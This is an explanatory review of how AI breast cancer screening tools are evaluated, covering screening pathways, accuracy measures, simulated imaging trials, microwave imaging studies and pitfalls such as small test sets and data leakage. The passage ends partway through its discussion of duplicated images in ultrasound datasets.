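# Safety and reliability of AI-assisted breast cancer detection: from simulated and small-dataset results to clinical use

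## How breast screening works and how an AI reader is scored

Breast cancer screening is the routine X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while treatment is most likely to work. Breast cancer is the most frequently diagnosed cancer in women, with about 2.3 million new cases worldwide in 2020. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction in breast cancer deaths among women invited to screening at roughly 20% to 40%, though researchers still dispute the size of the benefit. Few of the women screened have cancer. In 2024/25 the English programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

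Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) programs on large collections of mammograms (breast X-rays) to pick out the ones that show cancer, and some have tried the same with newer techniques such as microwave imaging. These systems often score very well on simulated images or a small set of past cases but then behave differently in a working clinic. A system's effect on patients depends on both its accuracy and where it is used in the screening process, so judging it requires knowing what happens to a mammogram after the X-ray is taken.

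### From image to outcome

The English programme is a good example because the NHS publishes its rules in detail. The programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. A mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view), so a standard examination has four images. If the images are too unclear to read, the woman comes back for new ones. The NHS flowchart *Breast screening care pathway* lists this as a "technical recall". Technical recalls don't count towards the recall rate, which includes only women called back for further tests.

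Two trained people then read every examination, and each decides whether to recall the woman or return her to routine screening. *Breast screening pathway requirements* makes this double reading compulsory in England, and it is the usual practice in organised European programmes. In the United States one radiologist normally reads alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how double reading varies between UK services. Only some second readers can see the first reader's opinion. Some services send a case to arbitration only when the readers disagree, while others send every case that either reader wants to recall. A study that compares an AI system with "the second reader" may therefore be making quite different comparisons at different sites.

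According to the NHS's *Arbitration guidance*, the arbitrator can raise specificity and lower the recall rate but cannot raise the sensitivity of the reading. This is because a case never reaches the arbitrator if both readers pass a cancer as normal.

A recalled woman should get an appointment at an assessment clinic within three weeks of her screen. Staff there carry out triple assessment, which consists of more imaging (usually mammograms and ultrasound), a clinical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy. A multidisciplinary team reviews every biopsy result. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* recommends that services word the invitation carefully, because recall causes significant anxiety and most recalled women do not have cancer.

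A normal result does not rule out cancer. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, about 8 of every 1,000 women screened are diagnosed with cancer, and about 3 more develop an interval cancer before their next appointment. When reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms of 100 women with interval cancers, typically 80 look normal even in hindsight, 13 show a cancer that most readers would have missed, and 7 show one that most would have caught. Better human reading could therefore catch perhaps a fifth of interval cancers. Only testing can establish whether software can find signs in the other 80 that people cannot see.

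Because of interval cancers, researchers also cannot score a screening test on the day it is done. The reference standard has to combine biopsy results with follow-up, and researchers choose different follow-up periods. Ciurescu and colleagues accepted studies that followed women with negative results for at least 12 months. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, which covers the three years between screens and the next screen itself. Longer follow-up includes more cancers that were faint or absent on the original images, which lowers measured sensitivity for both human readers and software.

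### What the software produces

An AI reader takes the images from one examination and returns a score, with a higher score meaning more suspicion. Each vendor has its own scale, so a score has no fixed meaning outside its own product. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed studies in which one product scored examinations up to 10 and another from 0 to 100. One research team set the cut-off for a positive result at about 9.57 on the first scale, and another team used 30 on the second.

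Many systems also mark the regions that look suspicious, which matters for both care and scoring. In the evaluation by Cushnan and colleagues, the vendor declined to supply scores or locations and gave only a yes or no for each woman, so the evaluators couldn't check whether the tool had picked up the same abnormality as the human reader. A system can then get credit for detecting cancer in a woman's left breast when it actually responded to a harmless shadow in the right. To address this problem, Kelly and colleagues scored their system by woman, by breast and by individual lesion.

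Scores at or above the decision threshold are flagged as suspicious, and lower scores count as clear. Some vendors supply several preset thresholds. The product used in Aberdeen for *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) came with four, ranging from the most specific to the most sensitive.

AI readers do not score every examination. The tool that Cushnan and colleagues tested was not meant for women with implants or previous breast surgery, or for examinations with more or fewer than four images. Human readers still have to read these examinations, and an accuracy figure that leaves them out covers a narrower group than the women who attend screening.

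### Four ways of using an AI reader

The most obvious arrangement replaces one of the two human readers with the software. The other human reads as before, and disagreements go to arbitration or to another person. Some researchers have modelled a version without arbitration, in which the service recalls any woman flagged by either the human or the software. More cautious versions count the software's opinion only when it matches the first reader's. De Vries and colleagues modelled two of these. In one, any agreement settles the recall decision; in the other, only an agreement *not* to recall does, and a second human reads everything else. They call both "triage", but other authors use other names, so the rule for handling disagreements is a safer guide than the label.

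In the more usual form of triage, the software scores each examination first, and the score determines how many people read it. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. In some other schemes, nobody reads the lowest-scoring examinations, and some schemes automatically recall the women with the highest scores. If the software gives a low score to an examination that shows a cancer, one radiologist still reads it under the MASAI rule, but in a scheme where nobody does, the cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or until the next screening round.

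A third option is to show the software's output to the radiologist during the normal reading, as marks or a score on the screen. The software makes no separate decision, and there may be no threshold. The relevant measure is therefore the accuracy of the radiologist and the software together, which the software's accuracy alone predicts poorly.

Finally, the software can act as an additional read after the humans have finished. In Aberdeen, readers did not see the AI result during routine double reading and arbitration. The system released the result only when the AI had flagged a case for recall and the humans had not, and experienced readers then reviewed the case. Because this arrangement can only add recalls, it cannot miss a cancer that double reading would have found. It also adds work, so de Vries and colleagues modelled it in combination with the labour-saving versions above as well.

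As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest using AI to support double reading by two humans, and suggest against replacing double reading with a single reader plus AI. Both recommendations are conditional, and the expert panel rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

### The measures, on 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have cancer, which is close to the English rate. An AI system reads every mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

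| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 496 | 560 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 9,424 | 9,440 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test flags, here 64 out of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, here 9,424 out of 9,920, or 95%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged women who have cancer, here 64 out of 560, or about 11%. Even at 95% specificity, roughly eight of every nine flags are false alarms, because women without cancer outnumber women with cancer by 124 to 1.

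Two more measures, the recall rate and the cancer detection rate, describe the programme as a whole. If every flag led to a recall, the recall rate would be 5.6% and the cancer detection rate would be 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. In practice, flagged cases often go to arbitration before any recall. Arbitration rules out some of the 496 false alarms, and perhaps a few of the 64 cancers too, so the PPV of a recall is usually higher than the PPV of an AI flag. Papers report both PPVs, and they are easy to confuse.

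Accuracy, the share of all women whom the system classifies correctly, is close to useless here. A program that never flagged anyone would find no cancers but still classify 99.2% of women correctly, compared with 94.9% for the system in the table.

The other figures also may not hold in a different setting. PPV depends on how common cancer is. In an enriched dataset where half the women had cancer, this system would have a PPV of 94%. Sensitivity depends on the reference standard. Suppose the 80 cancers are only those found at screening, and follow-up then finds 30 interval cancers, none of which the software flagged. Sensitivity would drop from 80% to 58% (64 out of 110), even though the images and the software are unchanged.

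Finding more cancers does not necessarily do more good, because some women are treated for slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. The *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) therefore treats sensitivity alone as insufficient, and also calls for data on the types of cancer a system finds and the number of interval cancers.

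### Moving the threshold

The 80% and 95% in the table belong to one threshold. Lowering it makes the system flag more women of both kinds, and raising it does the reverse. With invented but plausible figures for the same 10,000 women:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged | All women flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 90% | 8 | 992 | 10.6% | 7% |
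| As above | 80% | 95% | 16 | 496 | 5.6% | 11% |
| Higher | 70% | 98% | 24 | 198 | 2.5% | 22% |

As the threshold is lowered, the number of false alarms for each extra cancer found rises. Lowering it from the highest level to the middle one finds 8 more cancers and adds 298 false alarms, about 37 for each extra cancer. The next step down also finds 8 more cancers but adds 496 false alarms, or 62 for each.

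No formula gives the right threshold, but screening programmes do limit recall rates. *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* requires services to recall fewer than 10% of women at a first screen and fewer than 7% at later ones, with targets of 7% and 5%. If every flag meant a recall, the lowest threshold here would break both limits. Under the same standards, services should consider the recall rate alongside the cancer detection rate, since a service that finds unusually many cancers may have good reason to recall more women. A threshold that suits one hospital can also flag far too many women at another.

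Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold and so is useful for comparing products that score on different scales. Researchers draw the curve by plotting sensitivity against the share of healthy women flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random cancer case scores higher than a random cancer-free case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. But the AUC averages over all thresholds, including those no screening programme would use. Ciurescu and colleagues used it to compare products, but advise readers to give more weight to sensitivity and specificity.

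In a constructed example, two systems have the same average performance, an AUC of 0.875, but find very different numbers of cancers when they flag the same share of healthy women. System A's curve rises in a straight line to 80% sensitivity with 5% of healthy women flagged, then runs straight to the top corner, where the system flags everyone. System B's curve rises in a straight line to 95% sensitivity with 20% of healthy women flagged, then runs straight to the same corner. When each threshold is set so that the system flags 5% of healthy women, system A finds 64 of the 80 cancers and system B finds 19. System B does better if the programme can accept flagging 20% of healthy women. That rate is out of the question for recall but might be tolerable where a flag only brings in a second human reader.

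### Kinds of evidence

Where the numbers in such a table come from matters as much as their size. In past cases, the women whom readers recalled went through assessment, while the women they cleared had only follow-up. If the software flags a woman from the second group, nobody can go back and do a biopsy. The UK National Screening Committee paper calls this differential verification and regards most retrospective studies as biased by it. It also warns of a "laboratory effect": radiologists read differently in a test session than they do in a clinic. Some questions therefore need live patients, and the kinds of evidence run roughly from the most artificial to the most realistic:

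1. Simulation, in which computer models stand in for the patients and the imaging device, can answer whether a method could work in principle when the truth about every case is known exactly.
2. A small retrospective set can answer whether the system separates cancers from normal cases among the past images that its developers happened to have.
3. External validation can answer whether the finished system keeps its accuracy on patients from places that supplied none of its training data.
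4. Silent deployment, in which the system runs on live cases without affecting care, can answer whether it copes with a clinic's current machines and patients, and how many women it flags there at the chosen threshold.
5. A prospective trial, in which the output does affect care, can answer what happens to cancers found, recalls and interval cancers once real readers act on it.

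## Judging results obtained on simulated images

Simulation removes the doubt that real mammograms leave about who had cancer. Researchers place the cancer in a computer model of a breast themselves, so they know its exact position and outline. They can produce thousands of examples of a cancer or body type that clinics rarely see, and they can image the same model breast with two machines or at several doses without exposing anyone to radiation. *In silico imaging clinical trials* (Badano, 2021) makes this case and adds that simulated trials cost less and finish sooner. These advantages help only if the simulated images pose the same difficulties as real ones.

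An in silico trial is a trial run on computer models. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ran the first fully simulated imaging trial, VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation). VICTRE compared two kinds of X-ray imaging and did not test an AI product. But FDA scientists later used the same software to test AI, so its strengths and gaps apply to those tests too.

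### How VICTRE worked

In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) describe how they rebuilt a completed human trial in software to find out whether a simulation could have replaced it. The trial supported an application to sell a Siemens machine for digital breast tomosynthesis as a replacement for ordinary digital mammography. In tomosynthesis, the X-ray tube moves over the breast in an arc and takes a series of images, which a computer combines into thin slices. These slices can reveal a cancer that normal tissue above or below it would hide in a flat mammogram.

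The team first generated 3,000 simulated breasts. A program filled a breast-shaped outline with fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, arranged at random, at a resolution of 0.05 mm. The breasts fell into four density categories, from almost entirely fat to extremely dense. Dense breasts have more glandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as cancers do. A second program compressed each breast to a thickness of 3.5 to 6 cm, as a mammography machine would. The team dropped 14 breasts because of computing errors, leaving 2,986.

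Next they added cancers to 1,944 of the breasts, with up to eight lesions in each. Half of the lesions were masses and half were clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. Every mass had the same spiky-edged shape, was about 5 mm across, and was 2% denser than glandular tissue. Every cluster had the same five specks, each under 0.2 mm wide. The program placed the lesions at random in the parts of the duct system where cancers usually start.

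The team produced the images using Monte Carlo X-ray transport. The software simulates X-rays passing through the breast one at a time, using random numbers to determine whether each is absorbed, is scattered or passes straight through, with probabilities set by known physics. Adding up the X-rays that reach the detector gives an image with realistic graininess. The simulated machine matched the published specifications of the Siemens device. It took one image per breast for mammography and 25 for tomosynthesis, spread over a 50-degree arc.

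The last part was the reader, a simple statistical program called a channelised Hotelling observer. The team gave it small patches rather than whole mammograms, some with a lesion and some without, and it scored how likely each patch was to contain one. It was given the lesion's shape and location in advance, so it did not have to search. The program reduces each patch to five numbers, which measure how well the patch matches five round patterns of about the lesion's size. It then takes a weighted sum of the five, with the weights that best separate training patches with a lesion from those without. Thirty of these readers, each trained on a different random set of 100 pairs of patches, scored every test patch. Because each breast supplied several patches, the trial had 31,055 mammography cases and 27,960 tomosynthesis cases. The computing took about two weeks.

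### What the match with the human trial establishes

In the human trial, 31 radiologists read images of women who had been X-rayed both ways at seven sites. The VICTRE paper gives the number of women as 400 in its introduction but 326 in its description of the cohort, and 104 of the 326 had cancer. The standard errors in the table show the typical size of the chance error in each change.

| | Mammography AUC | Tomosynthesis AUC | Change (standard error) |
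|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions, simulated | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 (0.006) |
| All lesions, human | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 (0.017) |
| Masses, simulated | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 (0.008) |
| Masses, human | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcifications, simulated | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 (0.004) |
| Calcifications, human | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 (0.032) |

Both trials favoured tomosynthesis overall, and Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would probably have reached the same decision from the simulation alone. The comparison was fair in an important respect, because the team did not look at the tomosynthesis results while they were building the models. The gain from tomosynthesis was therefore a real prediction. The mammography AUC provides little evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because the team adjusted the lesions until the mammography results resembled published figures.

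The prediction was also easy to get right because, allowing for chance, the gain in the human trial could have been anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.08. Quite different simulated results would also have matched. The overall simulated gain also depends on the mix of lesions. VICTRE had equal numbers of masses and calcification clusters, whereas the radiologists reported 85 masses and 29 calcified lesions. Reweighting the simulated gains to that ratio raises the total from 0.059 to about 0.074, at the upper end of the human trial's range.

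The two trials had opposite results for calcifications. The true change in the human trial could be zero, but the difference between the two trials is more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Badano and colleagues suggest that patient movement may explain part of the difference. Tomosynthesis takes longer than mammography, so a real woman has more time to move and blur the smallest calcifications, while the virtual patients did not move. The human trial also took two views of each breast instead of one, and it counted any lesion containing some calcium as calcified.

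The table has another mismatch, which the paper does not discuss. On mammograms, the simulated readers did much better on calcifications than on masses (0.97 against 0.83), while the radiologists did worse (0.80 against 0.86). This is probably because the simulated readers were given the location to examine. Much of the difficulty of detecting a speck 0.2 mm wide is finding it in a whole breast. Badano later wrote that the effect of searching on the comparison between the two techniques was still unknown.

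So VICTRE is good evidence that simulation can help to choose between two similar machines. Many of its simplifications affect both machines about equally and cancel out in the difference. They still affect absolute figures, so an AUC of 0.96 on these patches does not show how many cancers anyone would find in a clinic.

### Testing AI on simulated breasts

Researchers can use the same software to test an AI system by changing one feature of the breast or the machine at a time. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes M-SYNTH, a public collection of about 45,000 simulated mammograms made with this software from 1,200 breast models. Half of the models contain a single mass, in one of three sizes and one of three densities, and the images were simulated at five radiation doses, from 20%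 to 100% of the recommended dose. The team trained a standard image-recognition network to detect whether a mass was present. For each combination of settings, they used 200 images for training, 50 for tuning and 50 for testing.

The network did better on larger and denser masses, and in most cases it did worst in dense breasts and best in fatty ones. Radiologists have the same difficulties, which suggests that the simulation is realistic in this respect. When the team trained the network on 410 real mammograms instead and tested it on the simulated ones, its scores fell but followed the same pattern.

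Differences in results between M-SYNTH's breast density categories could come from either density or breast size, because the dense breasts are small and thin and the fatty ones are large and thick. VICTRE used the same categories, and its mammography readers found calcifications most easily in the densest breasts (0.991) and least easily in the fattiest (0.923). Density should have the opposite effect, and the most likely explanation is that the densest breasts were only 3.5 cm thick and the fattiest 6 cm.

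M-SYNTH reports in its results section that dose had minimal impact and that the AUCs were similar. According to its abstract, however, the network performed best at doses below the recommended one. If that were true of real screening, women could have both less radiation and better detection. But the best result is only the highest of five nearly equal AUCs, each measured on 50 test images. If half of those images contain a mass, an AUC near 0.9 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, although using the same breasts at every dose makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

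The design also made dose less likely to affect the results. The test used fatty breasts, where masses are easiest to see, and M-SYNTH has no calcifications, which are the lesions most likely to disappear in a grainy image. The team also shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which averages away much of the graininess that a lower dose adds. The finding is worth testing in a better experiment, but it does not support lowering the dose in a clinic.

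*T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva et al., 2025) extended the approach to tomosynthesis. Its collection has 9,000 images, half with a lesion, and pairs a mammogram with a tomosynthesis scan of the same breast. It varies breast density, lesion density and lesion size, but not dose. The lesions are more realistic than M-SYNTH's because a growth model lets them spread more easily into soft tissue than into stiff tissue. The task was also harder because the network had to mark where the lesion was. The network again did better with larger or denser lesions and less dense breasts.

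In the more useful test of T-SYNTH, Wiedeman and colleagues trained one set of networks on real images from a US collection and another set on the same images plus simulated ones, then tested both on images of real patients. Adding the simulated images improved detection. In another experiment, they kept the number of training images at 800 and could replace nearly 60% of the real ones with simulated ones without lowering average performance. The results varied a lot from run to run, which the team attributes to small test sets. They also tried a generative AI model, which learns to draw lesions from examples and uses no physics. After tuning on 16 real lesions, it produced better training data than T-SYNTH did.

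These experiments use simulated images to train models and to test them, and the two uses require different standards of proof. Simulated training images only need to improve the model, and a test on real patients will show whether they do. When the test images are simulated, they have to represent real patients, and making them too easy inflates the score.

### What may be missing

A reader can start judging a simulation study by listing what its virtual patients lack. VICTRE's breasts had no chest muscle, and its lesions did not push or pull on the tissue around them. It also left out architectural distortions (places where the tissue looks pulled out of shape) and asymmetries, which together made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial. The only abnormalities in M-SYNTH and T-SYNTH are masses. Simulated images also differ from clinical ones, which manufacturers process with secret software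 that changes sharpness and contrast. Wiedeman and colleagues attribute much of the gap between T-SYNTH and real scans to this processing.

Some omissions hardly matter, and researchers can find out which by giving people the same task in real and artificial images. Houbrechts, Cockmartin and colleagues (2025), in *A virtual imaging study of microcalcification detection performance in digital breast tomosynthesis*, did this with four kinds of background. One was real tomosynthesis scans of 142 healthy breasts, and the other three were phantoms (artificial stand-ins for a breast). The phantoms were a computer-generated texture of fat and glandular tissue, a box of water and acrylic balls that they scanned on a real machine, and a digital copy of the box. They inserted the same simulated calcification clusters into all four backgrounds, and three medical physicists searched for the clusters.

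The physicists' average AUC was 0.70 in the patient images, 0.74 in the computer-generated texture and 0.76 in both versions of the box. The team had decided beforehand to treat two backgrounds as equivalent if it could rule out an AUC difference of more than 0.1. By that test, only the computer-generated texture was equivalent to the patient images.

"Equivalent" is a generous description, because a margin of 0.1 would allow a difference larger than the whole benefit of tomosynthesis in VICTRE, which was 0.059. All three phantoms were also easier to read than the patient images. About 29% of the places that readers marked in patient images were false alarms, compared with 10% to 15% in the phantoms, probably because real breasts contain ligaments, ducts and vessels that can look like specks of calcium. In patients, readers found 53% of the clusters where the tissue was least dense and 40%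 where it was densest. They found 52% to 55% in the phantoms, so the phantoms were about as easy as the least dense parts of a real breast.

Developers often defend a simulation by showing that its images match real ones on some statistic, but such a match is weak evidence that the simulated images are as hard to read. In this study, the computer-generated background differed from the patient images by 34% on a standard measure of texture, and the digital box by only 3%. Yet detection results on the computer-generated background were closer to those on patient images.

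### When training and test images share a source

If one program makes both the training and the test images, an AI system can score well by learning features specific to that program's images. M-SYNTH's main results have this limitation. They also show how specific the learning can be, since a network trained on breasts of one density did worse on breasts of another, although the same software had made both.

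The problem is more serious in a smaller study. Alfaro Vergara, Araya Caro and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Dataset for the Comparative Analysis*, simulated 30 breasts with the VICTRE software and trained 13 networks to trace the outline of a tumour. They took ten neighbouring slices from the region around each tumour, treated every slice as a separate case, and split the 230 slices at random into training and test sets. Slices of the same tumour could therefore appear in both sets, which is a form of data leakage. The best network scored 85% on a measure of overlap with the true outline, but part of that score may come from testing it on tumours that were also in its training set.

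The team then mixed in 20 slices from real patients and reported 79% accuracy on 25 test slices from the mixture. With a random split, only about two of those 25 would be real. The result suggests that adding a few real images does not greatly reduce accuracy, but it does not measure performance on patients. The team also describes the VICTRE software as "FDA-cleared", but the FDA scientists present it in their own papers as open-source research code and mention no clearance.

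### How to judge whether a simulation is credible

In *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024) propose a systematic way to check simulated trials. The group came from the FDA, the device maker Medtronic and two British research institutes. They start from the fact that such a trial links several separate models: one of the patient, one of the device, a method for generating a varied group of patients, and sometimes a model of the clinician. An error in any of them can spoil the result. Two errors can also offset each other, so that the trial gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

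For that reason they want researchers to test each part of a simulation before testing the whole. Researchers first decide what question the simulation should answer, how anyone will use the answer, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The greater the possible harm, the stricter the checks. Researchers then confirm that the code solves its equations correctly, compare the device model with laboratory measurements, and compare the patient model with real patient data that wasn't used to build it. Next they test the patient and device models together, then compare the whole virtual group with a real population. At each stage they also estimate how far uncertain inputs could shift the result.

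The framework includes a grading scale for that last comparison. A simulation gets a higher grade if the real data come from many patients at several centres and cover the full range of people who will use the device. The grade is also higher if the researchers compared whole distributions, not just averages, and checked the same outcome they later rely on. VICTRE would score well on some of these points, since its human data came from seven sites. It would score less well on the match between outcomes, because the radiologists searched whole images and judged how likely cancer was, while the simulated readers only judged whether a known shape was present at a known spot.

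Two observations by Pathmanathan and colleagues apply directly to VICTRE. First, virtual patients often vary less than real ones, and they suggest that a group with the right average but too little variety may be good enough for planning a trial but not for replacing one. Second, they list ways to validate each kind of model, with published examples, but they know of none for models of clinicians. Earlier studies give some support to VICTRE's type of reader, which they found to follow human performance for roughly round targets on backgrounds without strong directional patterns. Breast tissue fits this description less well because it contains ducts and ligaments.

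The framework mainly covers physics-based models. The methods for checking these models are not yet integrated with those for checking machine learning, so a study that tests AI on simulated patients has to pass both kinds of checks.

### Microwave imaging, from simulation to patients

In VICTRE, many errors cancelled because two machines imaged the same virtual breasts. Errors can't cancel this way when a new technique has no established one to compare against, and Badano argues that simulations of such a technique need much stronger validation. Microwave breast imaging is one such technique, and its developers relied on simulation for years before they had data from patients.

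Microwave breast imaging sends weak radio waves through the breast, without X-rays or compression, and records how the tissue changes them. It depends on cancer and healthy tissue having different electrical properties. *Machine Learning Approaches for Automated Lesion Detection in Microwave Breast Imaging* (Rana, Dey and colleagues, 2019) reports that early work found up to a fivefold difference, but later measurements found a contrast that large only between cancer and fat. Between cancer and healthy glandular tissue, it was under 10%. A simulation that uses the fivefold figure throughout the breast will make tumours far too easy to find, especially in dense breasts.

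The first neural networks for the task learned entirely from simulated cases. *Machine Learning in Microwave Medical Imaging and Lesion Detection* (Shao, 2025) traces them to 2007, when one researcher trained a network on 7,000 cases, all variations on a single simplified breast with the tumour in different places or absent. A 2018 system was designed to distinguish harmless tumours from cancers. Its developers gave the harmless ones smooth edges and the cancers spiky edges, then placed them in three virtual breasts. Real tumours tend to differ in this way, but not reliably, and a network trained on such data can only learn the rule its developers wrote. In another study, the network identified every breast with a tumour, but all the tumours were spheres of one of two sizes.

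The next step was to scan physical phantoms. Researchers at the University of Manitoba published 1,257 scans of phantoms with shapes taken from magnetic resonance images, and another team built 1,000 simple phantoms in a beaker. The antennas, electronic noise and small positioning errors were now real, but the tissue was still artificial and much simpler than in a real breast. The number of scans can also give a false impression of variety, as with Manitoba's 1,257, which came from no more than 79 phantoms.

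The 2019 study by Rana and colleagues was, by their account, the first to apply machine learning to microwave scans of patients. They used MammoWave, an Italian device with two antennas that circle the breast while the woman lies face down. They scanned 23 breasts, 11 of them with an abnormality, from 18 women and took 40 signals from each breast. Two of the methods they tried were less than 60% accurate, and the best reached 98%. With so few breasts, that figure depends heavily on how they divided the data between training and testing. If they split the signals at random without keeping each breast's 40 together, the program would have been trained on signals from every breast it was tested on.

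A larger study followed. Rana, Dey and colleagues (2021), in *Radial Basis Function for Breast Lesion Detection from MammoWave Clinical Data*, tested 61 breasts from 35 women and reported 91% accuracy, with 84.4% sensitivity and 97.2% specificity. Accuracy had fallen from 98%, although the two studies used different signals and methods. (Shao's review describes the 61 breasts as phantoms and gives the specificity as 95.5%, but the study itself is clear that they belonged to patients.)

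Those figures measure how well the program told breasts with any abnormality, including cysts and harmless calcifications, from breasts with none, rather than how well it detected cancer. Of the 33 abnormalities with a final diagnosis, 22 were benign and 11 were malignant. In screening, flagging a benign lesion is a false alarm. If the program flagged benign lesions as often as it flagged lesions in general, its specificity for cancer would be about 59%, not 97%. Each missed cancer would lower the sensitivity for cancer by nine percentage points, because there were only 11 cancers.

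The researchers also tried different numbers of signal components, from 80 down to 40, and the 91% came from the setting that did best on these same 61 breasts. Without that processing step, the accuracy was about 80%. They noticed that the program tended to miss lesions under 10 mm, which screening most needs to find.

Two other clinical studies recruited different groups of participants. The SAFE study, which tested a different microwave system, recruited women already due for a biopsy. This is a better test of whether microwaves can distinguish cancer from a benign lesion, because a biopsy gives a firm diagnosis. But all of these women already had a suspicious finding, so such a study cannot establish how often the system would raise a false alarm in healthy women, who make up nearly all of a screening clinic's patients.

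MammoWave also went into a multicentre trial with 353 women. Using several hospitals shows whether results hold with different staff and patients, which a study at one or two sites cannot do. At the English rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, 353 women attending routine screening would include about three with cancer. A trial of that size therefore has to recruit many women with known abnormalities to measure sensitivity, which means it does not test screening. In 2025 Shao described MammoWave as still going through clinical validation at several European hospitals.

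## Judging results from small or selected sets of past images

When developers first test an AI reader on data from real patients, they usually use archived images. They take mammograms or ultrasound scans from women whose outcomes they already know, train the system on some of the images and test it on the rest. This costs little and puts nobody at risk. The results are often excellent, but several faults can make them look better than they should. A reviewer can catch many of these faults from the published paper, and the quickest check is to count the cancers in the test set.

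### How much could be chance

If a system finds 18 of the 20 cancers in its test set, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If its true sensitivity were at the lower limit, it would find 18 or more of 20 cancers only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, it would find 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The result could therefore come from a system that misses nearly a third of cancers or from one that misses almost none. If the system finds 180 of 200 cancers instead, the measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

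Only the cancers count towards this interval. Adding 10,000 normal mammograms to the 20 cancers would make the specificity very precise but leave the sensitivity as uncertain as before. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) give an example in *Label leakage through file headers*. They had planned to compare different kinds of model on KAU-BCMD, a public collection of mammograms from King Abdulaziz University. Their copy covered 1,000 breasts, but the quarter set aside for testing would have included only about 15 with suspicious findings. They calculated that the test could detect only AUC differences of roughly 0.15 or more, but they were looking for differences of 0.02.

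Small test sets also make model rankings unreliable. Al Shafi, Zunayed and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bidirectional Task Interaction for Joint Segmentation and Classification of Breast Ultrasound*, point out that each image in their main test set accounts for 0.87 percentage points of accuracy. On a set of that size, a model that scores about two points higher than another has classified two or three more images correctly.

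These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Four images of one woman contain less information than one image each of four women, so a study that counts images instead of women will usually report an interval that is too narrow.

### Data leakage

Data leakage means information from the test cases reaches the model during training or tuning. It often happens because researchers split a collection randomly by image instead of by patient. INbreast, a widely used set of digital mammograms, has nearly four images per woman. Suppose researchers train on a random 80% of the images. If a woman has four images and one is in the test set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set. The network can then learn to identify that woman's breast and output the label that went with it in training.

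The largest measured drop in accuracy in mammography comes from *Lightweight Vision Transformers for Mammography*, which tested several compact networks on four public image collections, including INbreast. The networks at first reached 98% to 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to around 87% when the researchers split the images by patient and used stricter cross-validation (repeated testing in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set). Because they made both changes at once, patient overlap between the training and test images may not explain the whole drop.

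The same patient can end up in both the training and test data even when researchers follow an official split. CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film mammograms, has one part for masses and one for calcifications, each with its own training and test sets. Within each part, no patient is in both sets. But some women had both kinds of lesion, and Toufah and colleagues found that 31 patients are in both the training and test data if researchers combine the two parts and keep the official splits. That is only about 2% of the patients, so the overlap probably inflates results only slightly.

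The BUSI collection of breast ultrasound images has more serious faults. It contains 780 images from 600 women, and by April 2023 other papers had cited it 298 times. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, compared every pair of images by computer, then checked the matches by eye. They found that 155 images were copies, or near copies, of others in the collection. Another 70 showed the armpit instead of the breast, and at least 19 had doubtful labels, with some lesions appearing under both "benign" and "malignant". Removing all of these would leave at most 529 images. A separate audit in *Deep Learning for Describing Breast Ultrasound Images with BI-RADS Terms* used a different matching program and similarly found that 150 images had a nearly identical copy, and 8 of those had a copy in a different class.

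Al Shafi and colleagues simulated 1,000 random splits of the BUSI images by image and found that, on average, 32.5% of the test images had a duplicate in the training set. Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound*, measured how duplicates affected a network that outlines tumours. Its average Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.751 with the duplicates and between 0.714 and 0.721 without them, depending on which of three methods the team used to remove them.

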